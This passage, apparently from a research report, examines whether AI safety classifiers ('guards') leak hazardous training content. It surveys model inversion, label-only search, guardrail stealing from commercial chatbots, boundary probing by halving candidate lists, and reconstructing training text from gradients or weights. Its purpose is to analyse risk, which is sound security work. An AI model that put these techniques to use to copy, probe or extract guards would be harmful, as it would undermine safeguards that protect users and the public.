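Nobody can list every possible photograph in this way. Fredrikson and colleagues trained three face classifiers on black-and-white photographs of 40 people. Starting from a blank image of about 10,300 pixels, they adjusted the pixels to raise a classifier's score for a chosen person. Their main experiments used gradients, which require the weights. People recruited online used the resulting images to pick the right person out of a line-up in up to 87% of cases.

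Fredrikson and colleagues also tried reconstructing faces with scores alone, estimating the gradient by changing the pixels slightly and watching the score. Each step then takes roughly 20,600 queries. On the simplest classifier, the reconstruction took about a minute, and the images looked identical to those made with gradients. The two deeper networks needed thousands of steps. The researchers estimated 50 to 80 days for a single face, which works out at 60 to 100 million queries.

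The simplest classifier was easy to attack because it has one weight per pixel for each person, and training turns those weights into something like a blurred portrait. Deeper networks don't store faces so directly. Searching for pixel values that raise a deeper network's score tends to produce images that score highly but don't look like anything, according to *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024).

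### Searching with a face generator

Later researchers searched among faces instead of pixels. They first trained an image generator on public photographs to turn a list of numbers into a realistic face. A small change to the numbers gives a slightly different face. The generator is the prior, the knowledge the searcher has before querying the classifier.

With this help, verdicts alone can be enough. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) attacked a classifier trained to recognise 1,000 people from the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs. Their generator had seen only other people from the same collection. They generated random faces until the classifier gave one the name of the person they were targeting. Then they tested 32 variations in all directions around that face and moved away from those that got a different name.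 Once all 32 got the right name, they repeated the process with larger variations. They were looking for the middle of the region that the classifier assigns to that person, on the assumption that a face far from the boundary is the most typical.

A separate classifier recognised the right person in 75.67% of the final images, which took 10,000 to 16,000 queries per face. At the smallest circle, it recognised the right person in only 23% of images. An image can therefore get the right verdict from the attacked classifier long before it looks like the right person.

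Scores improved results modestly. Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, trained a small program by trial and error to propose faces to a generator, rewarding it when the classifier's score for the target rose and the scores for other people stayed low. After 40,000 rounds per person, it succeeded for 66% to 80% of the targets, depending on the network under attack. The verdict-only method of Kahla and colleagues reached 58% to 73% in the same tests. An older score-based method reached only 41% to 57%, so scores don't help much unless the search uses them well.

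The larger advantage of scores may be at the start of the search. A search with verdicts can't begin until the generator happens to produce a face with the right label, and Han and colleagues point out that for some people this might never happen. The five billion attempts in the recipe example reflect the same problem. With scores, the search can begin anywhere, because even a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 shows which direction to go.

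An attacker can also use verdicts to approximate scores. In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) estimated how far inputs lie from the classifier's decision boundary, converted those distances into approximate scores, and trained a reconstruction model on those scores.

### Why the search needs plausible candidates

The bit count shows how much of each face came from the generator. In the verdict-only method, 16,000 queries give at most 16,000 bits, or 2 kilobytes, about whether images match the target. Kahla and colleagues used colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, which take up about 12 kilobytes each uncompressed. A compressed image would be smaller, but compression also relies on prior knowledge of what images look like. The attack used the verdicts to select a face from those the generator could already draw, and the generator supplied general details such as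 two eyes and the way light falls on a cheek.

The results get worse when the generator fits the target less well. Han and colleagues repeated their tests with a generator trained on a different collection of photographs. The table gives success rates for CelebA on one network.

| What the searcher sees | Generator trained on the same collection | Generator trained on a different collection |
|---|---|---|
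| Scores (Han and colleagues) | 79.3% | 43.3% |
| Verdicts (Kahla and colleagues) | 72.1% | 41.0% |

Switching generators reduced accuracy more than four times as much as losing the scores did. The variety of the generator's training data also matters. For another set of celebrities, Kahla and colleagues' original generator was trained on only 33 people. Replacing it with one trained on the larger and more varied collection raised the success rate from 66% to 80%, even though the new photographs came from a different source.

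A later verdict-only method, *Unstoppable Attack* (2023), uses a different kind of image generator but still trains it on public pictures labeled with the classifier's verdicts.

To do the same with a guard, the outsider would need a generator that can write plausible versions of the hazardous text. A filtered generator is a poor choice. An unfiltered one that knows the subject would be better, but someone who has it can ask it directly and needs the guard only to choose between its answers.

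The difficult case lies between these two. Recipes have parts in common, just as faces resemble one another enough for a generator to draw a stranger. A rival who has baked other cakes can list sensible oven temperatures without knowing the right one. A guard that scored correctness could help the rival choose from that list, but a guard that scores only the topic would give every sensible temperature much the same score.

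Guards also have fewer labels than face classifiers. The middle of a face classifier's region for one person is a typical picture of that person, whereas the middle of a guard's "hazardous" region is a text that no small edit would make acceptable. For the bakery's guard, this might be a message that repeats "secret honey cake recipe" several times but contains no recipe.

There is little direct evidence from text classifiers. Zhou and colleagues list two methods for inverting them, and both need the classifier's weights. One of the two, *Text Revealer* (Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar, 2022), uses the language model GPT-2 as its prior.

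### Copying a guard from its answers

An outsider can also use a guard's answers to train a classifier that imitates it, which researchers call model stealing. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper about copying language models that act as judges, distinguishes this from recovering a model's internals, such as its weights. Copying the behaviour requires only a set of texts, the original model's answers, and another model to train. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports copying the guardrails of three commercial chatbots with a rule-matching rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in query costs.

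The copy learns from texts that the outsider wrote or collected and from the guard's answers to them, without access to the guard's training texts. Each verdict carries at most one bit, so 10,000 verdicts can transfer at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, from the guard to the copy. Any other knowledge in the copy comes from its own backbone and the outsider's texts.

Suppose the rival bakery submits thousands of sentences, and some mention chestnut flour. The copy will learn that the guard blocks chestnut flour. If the recipe also contains fennel but no sentence mentions it, the copy can only guess at fennel from what its backbone associates with the other ingredients. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat model stealing as a threat to a model's function and its owner's intellectual property, not as a way to reconstruct training examples.

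A high rate of agreement with the guard doesn't show that the copy has learned anything about correctness. If the test prompts differ only in topic, a copy could agree with the guard every time without being able to distinguish a working recipe from a failed one.

The copy does give the outsider full access to a model's weights and gradients. Zhou and colleagues' method for faces, LOKT, trains substitute models on a classifier's verdicts and then inverts the substitutes. One round of queries is enough for every face, whereas Kahla and colleagues had to start a new search for each person. But searching the copy can't extract more about the guard than the original answers contained. If those 10,000 bits were all about the topic, the copy's gradients will be too.

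### The boundary as an information hazard

The easiest thing to learn from a guard is its boundary, meaning which texts it blocks and which it allows. Training makes the guard good at this distinction, so each verdict can provide nearly one bit of information. Say the bakery's secret ingredient is one of 1,024 on a supplier's list, and the guard blocks any message that mentions it. The rival submits half the list, uses the verdict to tell which half contains the ingredient, and repeats the process with that half, which identifies the ingredient after ten verdicts.

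Knowing a guard's decision boundary can also help people reword a text so that the guard allows it, but evading a guard is different from extracting knowledge from it.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) offers a classification that helps in judging how harmful it is to know where the boundary lies. It defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which ideas or data are especially potent, even if they are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options and, in Bostrom's words, "faces a vast search task", so pointing to the most promising ones saves them work.

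A guard's boundary is mostly an attention hazard, because it shows what the developers considered dangerous enough to block. It could become an idea hazard if it revealed a connection the outsider had never thought of, for instance by blocking two harmless-looking ingredients only when they appear together. It would be a data hazard only if it revealed the details of the recipe. Bostrom also observes that trying to conceal an idea can suggest to an adversary that the idea is valuable, and an unexpected block could have that effect.

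False alarms make a block less informative. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate ingredients matters, and the guard blocks it along with 5% of the others. About 50 of the 51 blocked ingredients are then irrelevant, but the rival still has only about a twentieth as many to test. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so only the block on the real ingredient qualifies, but the rival can't tell which block that is.

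A guard's outputs might even reveal which documents it was trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes how to tell whether a given record was in a classifier's training data, by training a second model to recognise how the classifier's answers differ between records in that data and other records. The outsider must already have the record, so the method reveals no new text. But if it worked on a guard, someone with a thousand technical papers could learn which of them the developers had used as examples, and the guard's verdicts would suggest which of those the developers had labelled hazardous.

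## Reconstructing content from a guard's gradients

An outsider who has a guard's weights can follow the input gradient towards an input that the guard rates as almost certainly hazardous, instead of searching by trial and error. That input may still contain nothing worth knowing, because many inputs can get a high score.

### The inversion objective

Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, used a simple form of the method on classifiers that sort small photographs into ten categories, such as birds, cats and trucks. They chose a label, say "bird", and started from a plain grey image. At each step they computed how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's raw number for "bird", then moved all the pixels slightly in the direction that raised it:

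$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}(x_t + \eta\, g_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $g_t$ is the input gradient, $\eta$ is the step size, and "clip" keeps each pixel between black and white. Training a network involves much the same calculation, but changes the weights instead of the image.

Nothing in this formula favours images that look like photographs, so most later methods add an image generator as a prior. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, write the general objective as

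$$w^* = \arg\min_w \big(-\log P_T(y \mid G(w)) + \lambda\, L_{\text{prior}}(w)\big).$$

The search adjusts $w$, a list of numbers that the generator $G$ turns into an image $G(w)$. $P_T(y \mid G(w))$ is the probability that the target classifier $T$ assigns to the chosen label $y$ for that image. With natural logarithms, the first term is 4.6 when this probability is 0.01 and 0.01 when it is 0.99, so minimising it makes the classifier more confident in $y$. $L_{\text{prior}}$ is a penalty for unnatural images, often supplied by a second network trained to detect fakes, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The result, $w^*$, is the list that minimises the total.

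For a guard, $y$ would be "hazardous" and $G$ would be a language model. The first term would then stop being much help early on. If the score is $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the guard's raw number, then

$$\frac{d(-\log s)}{dz} = -(1-s).$$

The slope has size 0.5 at a score of 0.5, but only 0.001 at a score of 0.999. Once the guard is sure of the topic, the first term barely affects the text, and the prior fills in the details. Searches on face classifiers have the same problem, and Zhou and colleagues describe methods that avoid it by raising the raw number directly. That would help with a guard only if the raw number kept rising as the text became more accurate, and nothing in training on topic labels makes it do so.

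### Pictures from models that only judge

Some models can produce good images without being trained to. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image fits a caption. CLIP turns any image or text into an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers, and gives similar embeddings to images and captions that belong together. Fort and Whitaker picked a caption and changed an image until its embedding matched the caption's.

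When they changed the pixels directly, they got patterns that CLIP scored as an excellent match but that looked like noise to a person. They then built the image as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together, which spread the changes over large shapes as well as fine detail. They also shifted the image at random and added noise during the search, so that a pattern that worked only in one exact position did little to improve the score. After 100 steps, which took seconds on one graphics processor, they had coherent pictures of an Icelandic eruption and of Cambridge on a winter night. Without the layers, the shifts and noise gave the images some structure but didn't make them coherent.

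The layers encode only the structure that natural images have at every scale. They contain no information about volcanoes, so what the pictures showed must have come from CLIP. This is good evidence that a model trained only to evaluate inputs can be made to produce content.

The work on CLIP is weaker evidence about guards. CLIP was trained to match individual images with their captions, which favors keeping the details that distinguish one street from another. Training a guard to make a single distinction gives less incentive to keep such details. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models worked particularly badly for no obvious reason. They had to steer the search away from images containing text, because it tended to spell out the caption in the picture, and a picture of the word "volcano" does fit a caption about volcanoes. The same could happen with a guard, as with the message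 that only repeats "secret honey cake recipe".

A classifier with ordinary category labels can work too. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, then generated images of 1,000 kinds of object by adjusting each image to raise the classifier's score for that object. Their images scored 259 on one automatic measure of quality, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. They did much worse on another measure, where lower is better, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that the first measure gives higher scores to images that classifiers label confidently, and that their images are "essentially adversarial examples", meaning inputs optimised to produce a particular response from a classifier. They also started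 each search from a random blur with the average colours and patterns of real images of that object. An outsider without the training data would have to estimate those averages.

The same researchers trained classifiers to separate two categories, which is closer to what a guard does. Changing a picture of a horse to raise its "zebra" score added stripes. But they warn that a classifier trained on a very simple task may learn little about the objects themselves, and they ran into this problem in one version of the horse and zebra task. Inversion can only bring out features that the classifier needed for its task.

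### Yahoo's nudity detector

The closest case to a guard is open_nsfw, an image filter that Yahoo released in 2016. It scores how unsuitable each picture is for viewing at work. Mahadeokar and Pesavento, who announced the release, published the trained model but withheld the training images "due to the nature of the data". A guard's developers might also release the model but withhold its training data for this reason.

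A month later, the researcher Gabriel Goh used the filter's gradient to generate images. In *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw* (Goh, 2016), the prior was an image generator trained on an unrelated set of natural images. Its random outputs looked like abstract art and got low scores. When Goh searched for outputs with high scores, the results were clearly pornographic. Goh had used the released weights to produce the kind of content that Yahoo had kept private.

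Goh also searched for images with the lowest scores and got hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. The random images had already scored fairly low, so harmlessness alone didn't explain this. Goh suspected that the filter had learned the scenery from the harmless half of its training data. An outsider could therefore learn something about a guard's negative examples, which its developers may not have considered sensitive.

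This convincingly leaks a category, but it isn't evidence that Goh recovered any particular training photograph. Nobody outside Yahoo could have checked, since Yahoo never published the training photographs. A viewer can also recognise pornography from rough shapes and colours. For the bakery, the equivalent would be text that is obviously about a honey cake, which a rival could write without the guard.

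### High scores without a likeness

Face experiments have a clearer test of success because each label belongs to one person. Researchers usually run a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs, on the reconstruction and count a success if the predicted label matches the target person. By this test, several methods succeed more than 90% of the time.

Ho and colleagues re-examined 27 such set-ups, all but one on faces. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 each reconstruction along with four real photographs of the person, and asked whether they showed the same individual. Gemini had correctly classified 94% of matching pairs and 96% of mismatched pairs of real photographs. In every set-up, it matched fewer than 80% of the reconstructions to the right person. One method that scored 91% on the usual test scored 28% on this one. In another set-up, which used a generator trained on a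 poorly matched collection of faces, the score fell from 72.5% on the usual test to 1.6% on this one.

The exception was a dog-breed classifier, where the two tests gave 82% and 75%. This is only one setup, but breeds are general categories, like a guard's labels, and general categories may be easier to reconstruct than individuals.

Ho and colleagues then checked how often a second classifier still accepted the reconstructions that didn't resemble the person. As a control, they used ordinary photographs of other people, each given a random wrong name.

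| Private photographs | Second classifier | Failed reconstructions accepted | Ordinary mismatches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | InceptionV3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| FaceScrub | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| CelebA | FaceNet112 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

So the second classifiers were good at rejecting strangers and bad at rejecting strangers that someone had optimised to fool the first classifier. Ho and colleagues identify these false positives as a kind of adversarial example. The better-known kind is an image that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different label. Here it is the other way round. If $T$ is the classifier, $x$ a real photograph of the person, $x'$ the reconstruction and $O$ an ideal observer, then

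$$T(x') = T(x) \quad \text{but} \quad O(x') \neq O(x).$$

The label stays the same although the face has changed. Inversion tends to produce such images because it makes whatever changes raise the score. Classifiers rely partly on patterns that go with a label but mean nothing to a person, and adding those patterns often raises the score faster than drawing the right face. A second classifier trained on the same photographs for the same task probably relies on many of the same patterns, so it makes the same mistake.

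The input that a classifier scores highest can be quite unlike anything it was trained on. Mejia and colleagues found that their ordinary classifier gave its training images an average raw score of 11, but gave 150 to the "bird" they reconstructed. The classifier had already accepted the image as a bird after three steps, when it didn't look like one.

Stopping the search earlier can help. In *DiffMI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed faces from the embeddings that face-recognition systems store for each user. Beyond a certain point, a closer match to the embedding made the face less recognisable to other systems, so they stopped once the reconstruction matched as closely as two real photographs of the same person could. Other systems then recognised 84% to 93% of the faces, even when the original system had been built to resist inversion. But each embedding describes one particular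 face in detail, and people who download a guard don't get an embedding of each hazardous document.

False positives would be much harder to notice in content reconstructed from a guard. Anyone can see that a reconstructed face doesn't match a photograph, but a rival who recovers a plausible recipe has no original to compare it with. They could test the recipe by baking the cake, or check it with another guard, which might make the same mistake.

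### Which parts come from the classifier

Even a good reconstruction may depend little on what the classifier memorised. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, deleted about 98% of the pixels in every training photograph before training a face classifier. Inversion still produced images that a second classifier recognised 59% of the time. The figure was 63% for a classifier of similar accuracy trained on complete photographs.

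The classifier never received the missing pixels, so they can't have come from it. A few pixels were enough for it to learn how one person's face differs from another's, and the image generator supplied the rest. Torp and colleagues warn that deleting data may therefore not protect people's privacy. The result also means that a detailed reconstruction from a guard doesn't prove the guard had learned those details.

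In the opposite test, they shuffled the names on the photographs, so that the classifier could reach 99.6% accuracy on its training data only by memorising which photograph had which name. Inversion then failed completely, because each label now covered photographs of unrelated people, which had nothing in common for the search to find.

A guard's "hazardous" label also covers many texts that are related only by their subject and its vocabulary. Inversion should therefore recover the subject far more easily than a passage from any one document. A guard may still have memorised such passages, but the shuffled classifier shows that inversion can miss memorised data entirely.

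### Why words are harder than pixels

Text is made of discrete tokens, so it can't be changed in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. Language models represent each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient applies to those numbers. If the search changes them freely, it usually ends up with a list that matches no token, and replacing it with the nearest real token can undo the gain in score.

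Text Revealer (Zhang et al.) describes two further difficulties. Each position in a text has more than 30,000 possible tokens, compared with 256 possible settings for a pixel value, so even a text of 20 tokens has about $3.5 \times 10^{89}$ possible versions. A few wrong words can also make a sentence unreadable, whereas a few wrong pixels hardly affect a picture.

One solution, described in Zhou and colleagues' survey, is to let each position hold a weighted mixture of all the words and pick the word with the largest weight at the end. Text Revealer instead uses GPT-2 to choose the words. Zhang and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on public text of the same kind as the private text and collected common phrases to use as openings. As GPT-2 continued a phrase, they repeatedly adjusted its internal state in the direction that raised the classifier's probability for a chosen label, such as a four-star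 review.

They tested this on short messages labelled by emotion, with about 20 tokens each, and on Yelp reviews of about 134 tokens. In both cases they split one dataset at random, trained the classifier on 20% of it and gave the attacker the other 80%. This helps the attacker a lot, because it provides four times as much text as the classifier had, from the same source. The Yelp reviews in the two parts were presumably often about the same restaurants.

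The table gives the percentage of the private texts' words, leaving out very common ones, that each method recovered from a BERT classifier.

| Method | Emotion messages | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone, without the classifier | 59.4% | 73.2% |
| Gradient alone, without GPT-2 | 34.3% | 75.6% |
| Text Revealer, with both | 67.8% | 84.3% |

GPT-2 recovered most of the words without using the classifier, and the classifier's gradient added 8 to 11 percentage points. Word recovery is a poor measure of readability, though. On Yelp, the gradient alone (middle row) recovered more words than GPT-2 did, but Zhang and colleagues describe its output as meaningless combinations of tokens.

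The readable outputs were loose paraphrases at best. Zhang and colleagues matched some of them with the most similar private sentences. One private review praises the atmosphere of a Phoenix restaurant called the Parlor, and the matching output praises the Parlor for its Mexican food. The restaurant's name could easily have come from the public reviews. In another pair, the writer of the private sentence doesn't feel so exhausted all the time, but the writer in the reconstruction feels a little exhausted. On the Yelp data, a second classifier gave the intended star rating to only 34% of the outputs, when guessing would get 20%.

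The classifier correctly labeled 95% of the private Yelp reviews it was trained on but only 64% of the public ones, so it had clearly learned a lot about its training examples. Reconstruction from the gradient recovered little of that information as text.

Later work offers little more on this exact problem. The other text classifier attack in Zhou and colleagues' survey completes a planted sentence when the attacker already knows how it begins. Most newer methods use embeddings or a language model's outputs to reconstruct a message that someone has just submitted. One of them, Vec2Text, generates a text, computes its embedding, compares it with the target embedding and revises the text, sometimes until it matches the original in full. If a guard's operator exposed such embeddings, they might reveal users' messages but not the guard's training documents.

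### A likeness and a procedure

A reconstructed face is a success if people recognise it, which they can do even when every pixel is slightly off. But one wrong number can ruin a procedure, though the text may read just as well. For example, a cake that needs 40 minutes in the oven will burn if the reconstructed recipe gives 70.

Suppose the rival bakery recovered each of the recipe's ten settings with a probability of 0.84, about the share of words that Text Revealer recovered from Yelp. This is generous, since a recovered word may be in the wrong place. The rival would have only a 17% chance ($0.84^{10}$) of getting all ten settings right, and wouldn't know which ones were wrong.

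Among the image experiments, national flags come closest to an exact specification. A flag has a fixed number of stars and fixed proportions, and pictures of flags are common. Fort and Whitaker produced clearly recognisable flags but described them as "far from perfect". Producing a convincing volcano is therefore weak evidence that the method can produce a correct list of quantities.

The comparison has limits. Many procedures tolerate some variation. An experienced baker would also notice that 70 minutes is too long, and might need only one missing idea, such as the chestnut flour.

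Gradients are probably more useful for finding such telltale terms than for reconstructing recipes. For a given sentence, the input gradient roughly estimates how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the score at each position. Ranking tokens by this estimate would produce something like a blocklist.

### Does hardening make a guard easier to invert?

Attackers can also use gradients to find small changes that get a forbidden text past a guard. A common defence, which Santurkar and colleagues used on their image classifier, is adversarial training. Normally, training minimises the loss $L$ on each example $x$ with label $y$. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of the example:

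$$\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $\delta$ is a change no larger than $\varepsilon$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The classifier learns to ignore patterns that a tiny change can add or remove, and relies instead on larger features, which are usually the ones people see. This prevents inversion from raising the score with tiny patterns instead of recovering meaningful content. According to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), raising a hardened classifier's score adds meaningful features to an image, while raising an ordinary one's makes meaningless changes that people can't see.

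Mejia and colleagues pointed out the privacy risk early. Their hardened classifier needed 1,136 steps, instead of three, to accept the grey image as a bird, but by then the image looked like one type of bird in the training data, with a blue neck and a black body. Recognisable backgrounds appeared only where images in a category shared them, such as blue sky behind planes. Dogs appear in many settings, and their backgrounds came out as plain contrasting colours.

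Torp and colleagues tested the link in reverse by training face classifiers to rely more on the fragile patterns that adversarial training removes. They randomly assigned ten networks to ordinary or reversed training. The reversed training cut the reconstruction rate from 84% to 6.5%, but it also made the classifiers easier to fool. For three existing privacy defences, how easily small changes fooled the classifier predicted almost exactly how well the defence worked.

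A follow-up, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026), compared 13 ways of training a face classifier. It showed that some defences had looked effective only because researchers hadn't adapted the search to them. A different loss and a step size ten times larger raised the reconstruction rate against one defence from 10.5% to 69.2%. With these stronger searches, robustness also predicted leakage fairly well for defences and training methods that the original analysis had left out.

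Their results for adversarial training itself are harder to interpret because they depend on the classifier used to evaluate the images. The table shows the results of the standard search on FaceScrub. The last column gives the distance between the reconstruction and the person's real photographs, measured with a separate face-recognition network, so lower values mean a closer match.

| Classifier under attack | Recognised by an ordinary judge | Recognised by a hardened judge | Distance from real photographs |
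|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Mildly hardened | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Strongly hardened | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

The ordinary judge recognises most in images from the undefended classifier, and the hardened judge recognises most in images from the hardened ones. Smith and colleagues conclude that the usual test underestimates leakage from hardened classifiers. They may be right, but Ho and colleagues' findings suggest another explanation, that a judge trained in the same way as the target may share its mistakes. The distance measure doesn't show which explanation is correct. With the stronger searches, the undefended classifier gave the closest images of the three classifiers, at 0.712.

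The evidence that fragile classifiers are hard to invert is better than the evidence that hardening classifiers always makes them easier to invert. Both judges recognised very few images from the classifiers with reversed training, and the stronger searches barely helped. These results are for images, and Torp and colleagues leave open whether they apply to language models.

If it does apply to guards, developers face a trade-off between robustness and secrecy. An ordinary guard may give its highest scores to gibberish, which protects the knowledge it contains but also gives attackers many ways to confuse it. A guard hardened against gibberish, paraphrases and code words would have to respond more to meaning, so following its gradient would more often lead to readable text on the forbidden subject.

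That text may still be incorrect. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the same answer when the input changes slightly, and raising a recipe's oven temperature from 170 to 190 degrees is a slight change. If both versions of the recipe are labeled "secret", hardening the bakery's guard against such changes would push their scores closer together. The rival might then get a more fluent recipe from the hardened guard but learn even less about the temperature.

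## Recovering training text or a generator from released weights

Besides following a guard's gradients, someone who downloads it can examine the network's components, compare its weights with those of its backbone, or train it further for another purpose. With this access, they might recover texts from the guard's training set, such as the bakery's recipe card. They might also turn the guard back into a model that generates text, and so access what its backbone learned in pretraining. These risks are separate, because a guard that memorised none of its training texts can still contain a capable generator.

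### Filling in a missing word

Researchers usually test for memorised text with canaries, artificial sentences that they plant in the training data and later try to recover. In *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022) tried this on a BERT classifier that sorted Reddit posts into 100 forums. They planted a string of ten random words under the smallest forum's label, repeated it 100 times among 10,000 ordinary posts, then tried to recover the end of the string from its beginning. To fill the gap, they tried every word in the vocabulary and ranked the words by the probability the classifier gave the right forum. The method needs only the classifier's scores, but someone with the weights can run it without limit.

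The opening words were enough to make the classifier confident of the forum, so the missing word hardly affected the score. The researchers therefore planted helper strings under the other forums, with the same opening but different endings, so that only the ending distinguished the forums. The correct last word was then among the top 100 guesses in nine of ten runs, the last two words in three, and the last three in none. With only ten copies of the string, or with no helper strings, even the last word came up in only one run of ten.

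A guard's training set may include harmless texts that developers chose because they closely resemble hazardous ones. For example, training on a recipe for mustard and one for mustard gas teaches the guard to react to the word "gas". Such pairs mostly reveal the boundary between topics. They would expose the details of a procedure only if developers labelled a correct version hazardous and a nearly identical wrong version harmless.

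*Canary Extraction in Natural Language Understanding Models* (Parikh, Dupuy and Gupta, 2022) describes an attack that uses the weights directly, one of two attacks on text classifiers in the survey by Zhou and colleagues. It targeted the kind of model that works out what a user wants from a spoken command, and the canaries included "my pin code is" followed by four digits. For each missing position, the search started with a mixture of the ten digits and used gradients to adjust the mixture to minimize the model's loss on the whole sentence. In the best configuration, it recovered the full code half the time, compared with one time in 10,000 for guessing. It worked in about one trial in ten even when the code had appeared only once in the training data.

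That last figure is worrying for rare documents, but several things made the attack easier than it would be on a guard. The search covered only digits or, for another canary, 12 colours. The model was a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformers behind current guards. Its training labels also marked the role of individual words, which is more likely to make a model memorise those words than a single label for the whole document is. Three ordinary training choices together reduced the attack to guessing: randomly switching off parts of the network during training, stopping training early, and adding information about each word's spelling.

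Elmahdy and Salem (2023) describe a method called Mix and Match in *Deconstructing Classifiers*. They replaced the classifier's output layer, or head, which produces the labels, with the one BERT had used to predict missing words before fine-tuning. This hybrid, which they call the Frankenstein model, generates candidate words for a gap in a planted sentence. The intact classifier then ranks the candidates by how well each one fits the sentence's known label.

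They trained classifiers on 10,000 Yelp reviews or Reddit posts and used 14 short canaries, such as "King James is the best" and "children turned son open final". They tried to recover the last word of each canary given all the others. For comparison, they ranked the entire vocabulary with the classifier and took proposals from the original BERT, which had never seen the canaries. The table shows the right word's median position in the final ranking across the 14 canaries. The vocabulary had 22,413 words, so random ranking would put the right word at about 11,200.

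| Source of candidate words | Yelp, 5 copies | Yelp, 100 copies | Reddit, 5 copies | Reddit, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entire vocabulary | 2,434 | 2,953 | 3,245 | 407 |
| Hybrid model | 446 | 354 | 702 | 121 |
| Original BERT | 371 | 294 | 329 | 94 |

The top row shows what the classifier's labels contribute without a word predictor. Increasing the number of copies twentyfold made a large difference on Reddit but none on Yelp, possibly because the Reddit classifier had 100 labels and the Yelp classifier only five, so a Yelp label is less specific to any one sentence. A guard with a single "hazardous" label would be more like the Yelp classifier.

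The original BERT did slightly better than the hybrid in every column, so putting the old head back on the fine-tuned backbone recovered little that the public model couldn't supply. However, the hybrid produced shorter candidate lists for some of the strings of random words. This may be a trace of memorisation, since those words can't be predicted from ordinary English.

Even these results probably overstate what an attacker could do. The candidate lists seem to end at the position of the right word, and an attacker who didn't know it wouldn't know where to stop. Elmahdy and Salem also don't report how a classifier trained without the canaries would have ranked the words, and it might also have ranked "best" highly for a favourable review.

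They acknowledge that the number of missing words is the main limitation. A rival bakery that had all but one word of the recipe card could narrow down that word. If ten words were missing and each had 100 candidates left, $10^{20}$ versions of the card would still be possible. A rival with no card would have nothing to put into the model.

### Solving for the training set

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on 500 images each to tell two classes apart, such as animals and vehicles or odd and even digits. They recovered dozens of the training images from each network's weights, without needing a partial copy of the training data. The recovered images were a little noisy but easy to recognise.

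Their method uses a theorem about where training ends up. Let $\Phi(\theta; x)$ be the raw number that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to an image $x$, and let the label $y$ be 1 or −1. If training continues long after the network classifies every image correctly, the weights approach a solution of

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i),$$

apart from an overall scale. Here $\nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$ is the change in the weights that would raise the network's number for image $x_i$ fastest, and $\lambda_i$ is zero or positive. In other words, the finished weights are a weighted sum of contributions from individual training images. Haim and colleagues knew $\theta$ but not the images, so they started with random noise in place of the images and adjusted it, along with the $\lambda_i$, until the two sides of the equation nearly matched.

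Ordinary model inversion on the same networks produced blurry averages of each category. Matching the weights produced individual images, even though each label covered hundreds of them. A guard with few labels is hard to invert, but it may still be vulnerable to weight matching.

Only the training images closest to the decision boundary have a $\lambda_i$ above zero, so the others do not contribute to the equation. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to classifiers with more than two labels and to other losses, but it still depends on these boundary examples. For a guard, they would be the hazardous texts that look most harmless and the harmless texts that look most hazardous.

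Scale is a bigger obstacle. The animal and vehicle network had about 4 million weights, and its training images contained 1.5 million numbers, so there were more equations than unknowns. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* has 395 million weights and learned from about 198,000 documents. If each document had 500 tokens and each token took 1,024 numbers, there would be about 100 billion unknowns. The theorem also excludes networks with connections that skip layers, which every transformer has. Most of the information in a guard's weights comes from pretraining on other data. Haim and colleagues found that reconstruction got harder with more training images, and they left text for future work.

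A good match to the weights doesn't guarantee that the images are real, either. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that for two-layer networks, infinitely many other training sets can satisfy the same equation. For example, one can replace a training point with two points, shifted from it in opposite directions, whose contributions add up to the original's. If the training data never varies in the direction of the shift, the false points can be arbitrarily far from the real data.

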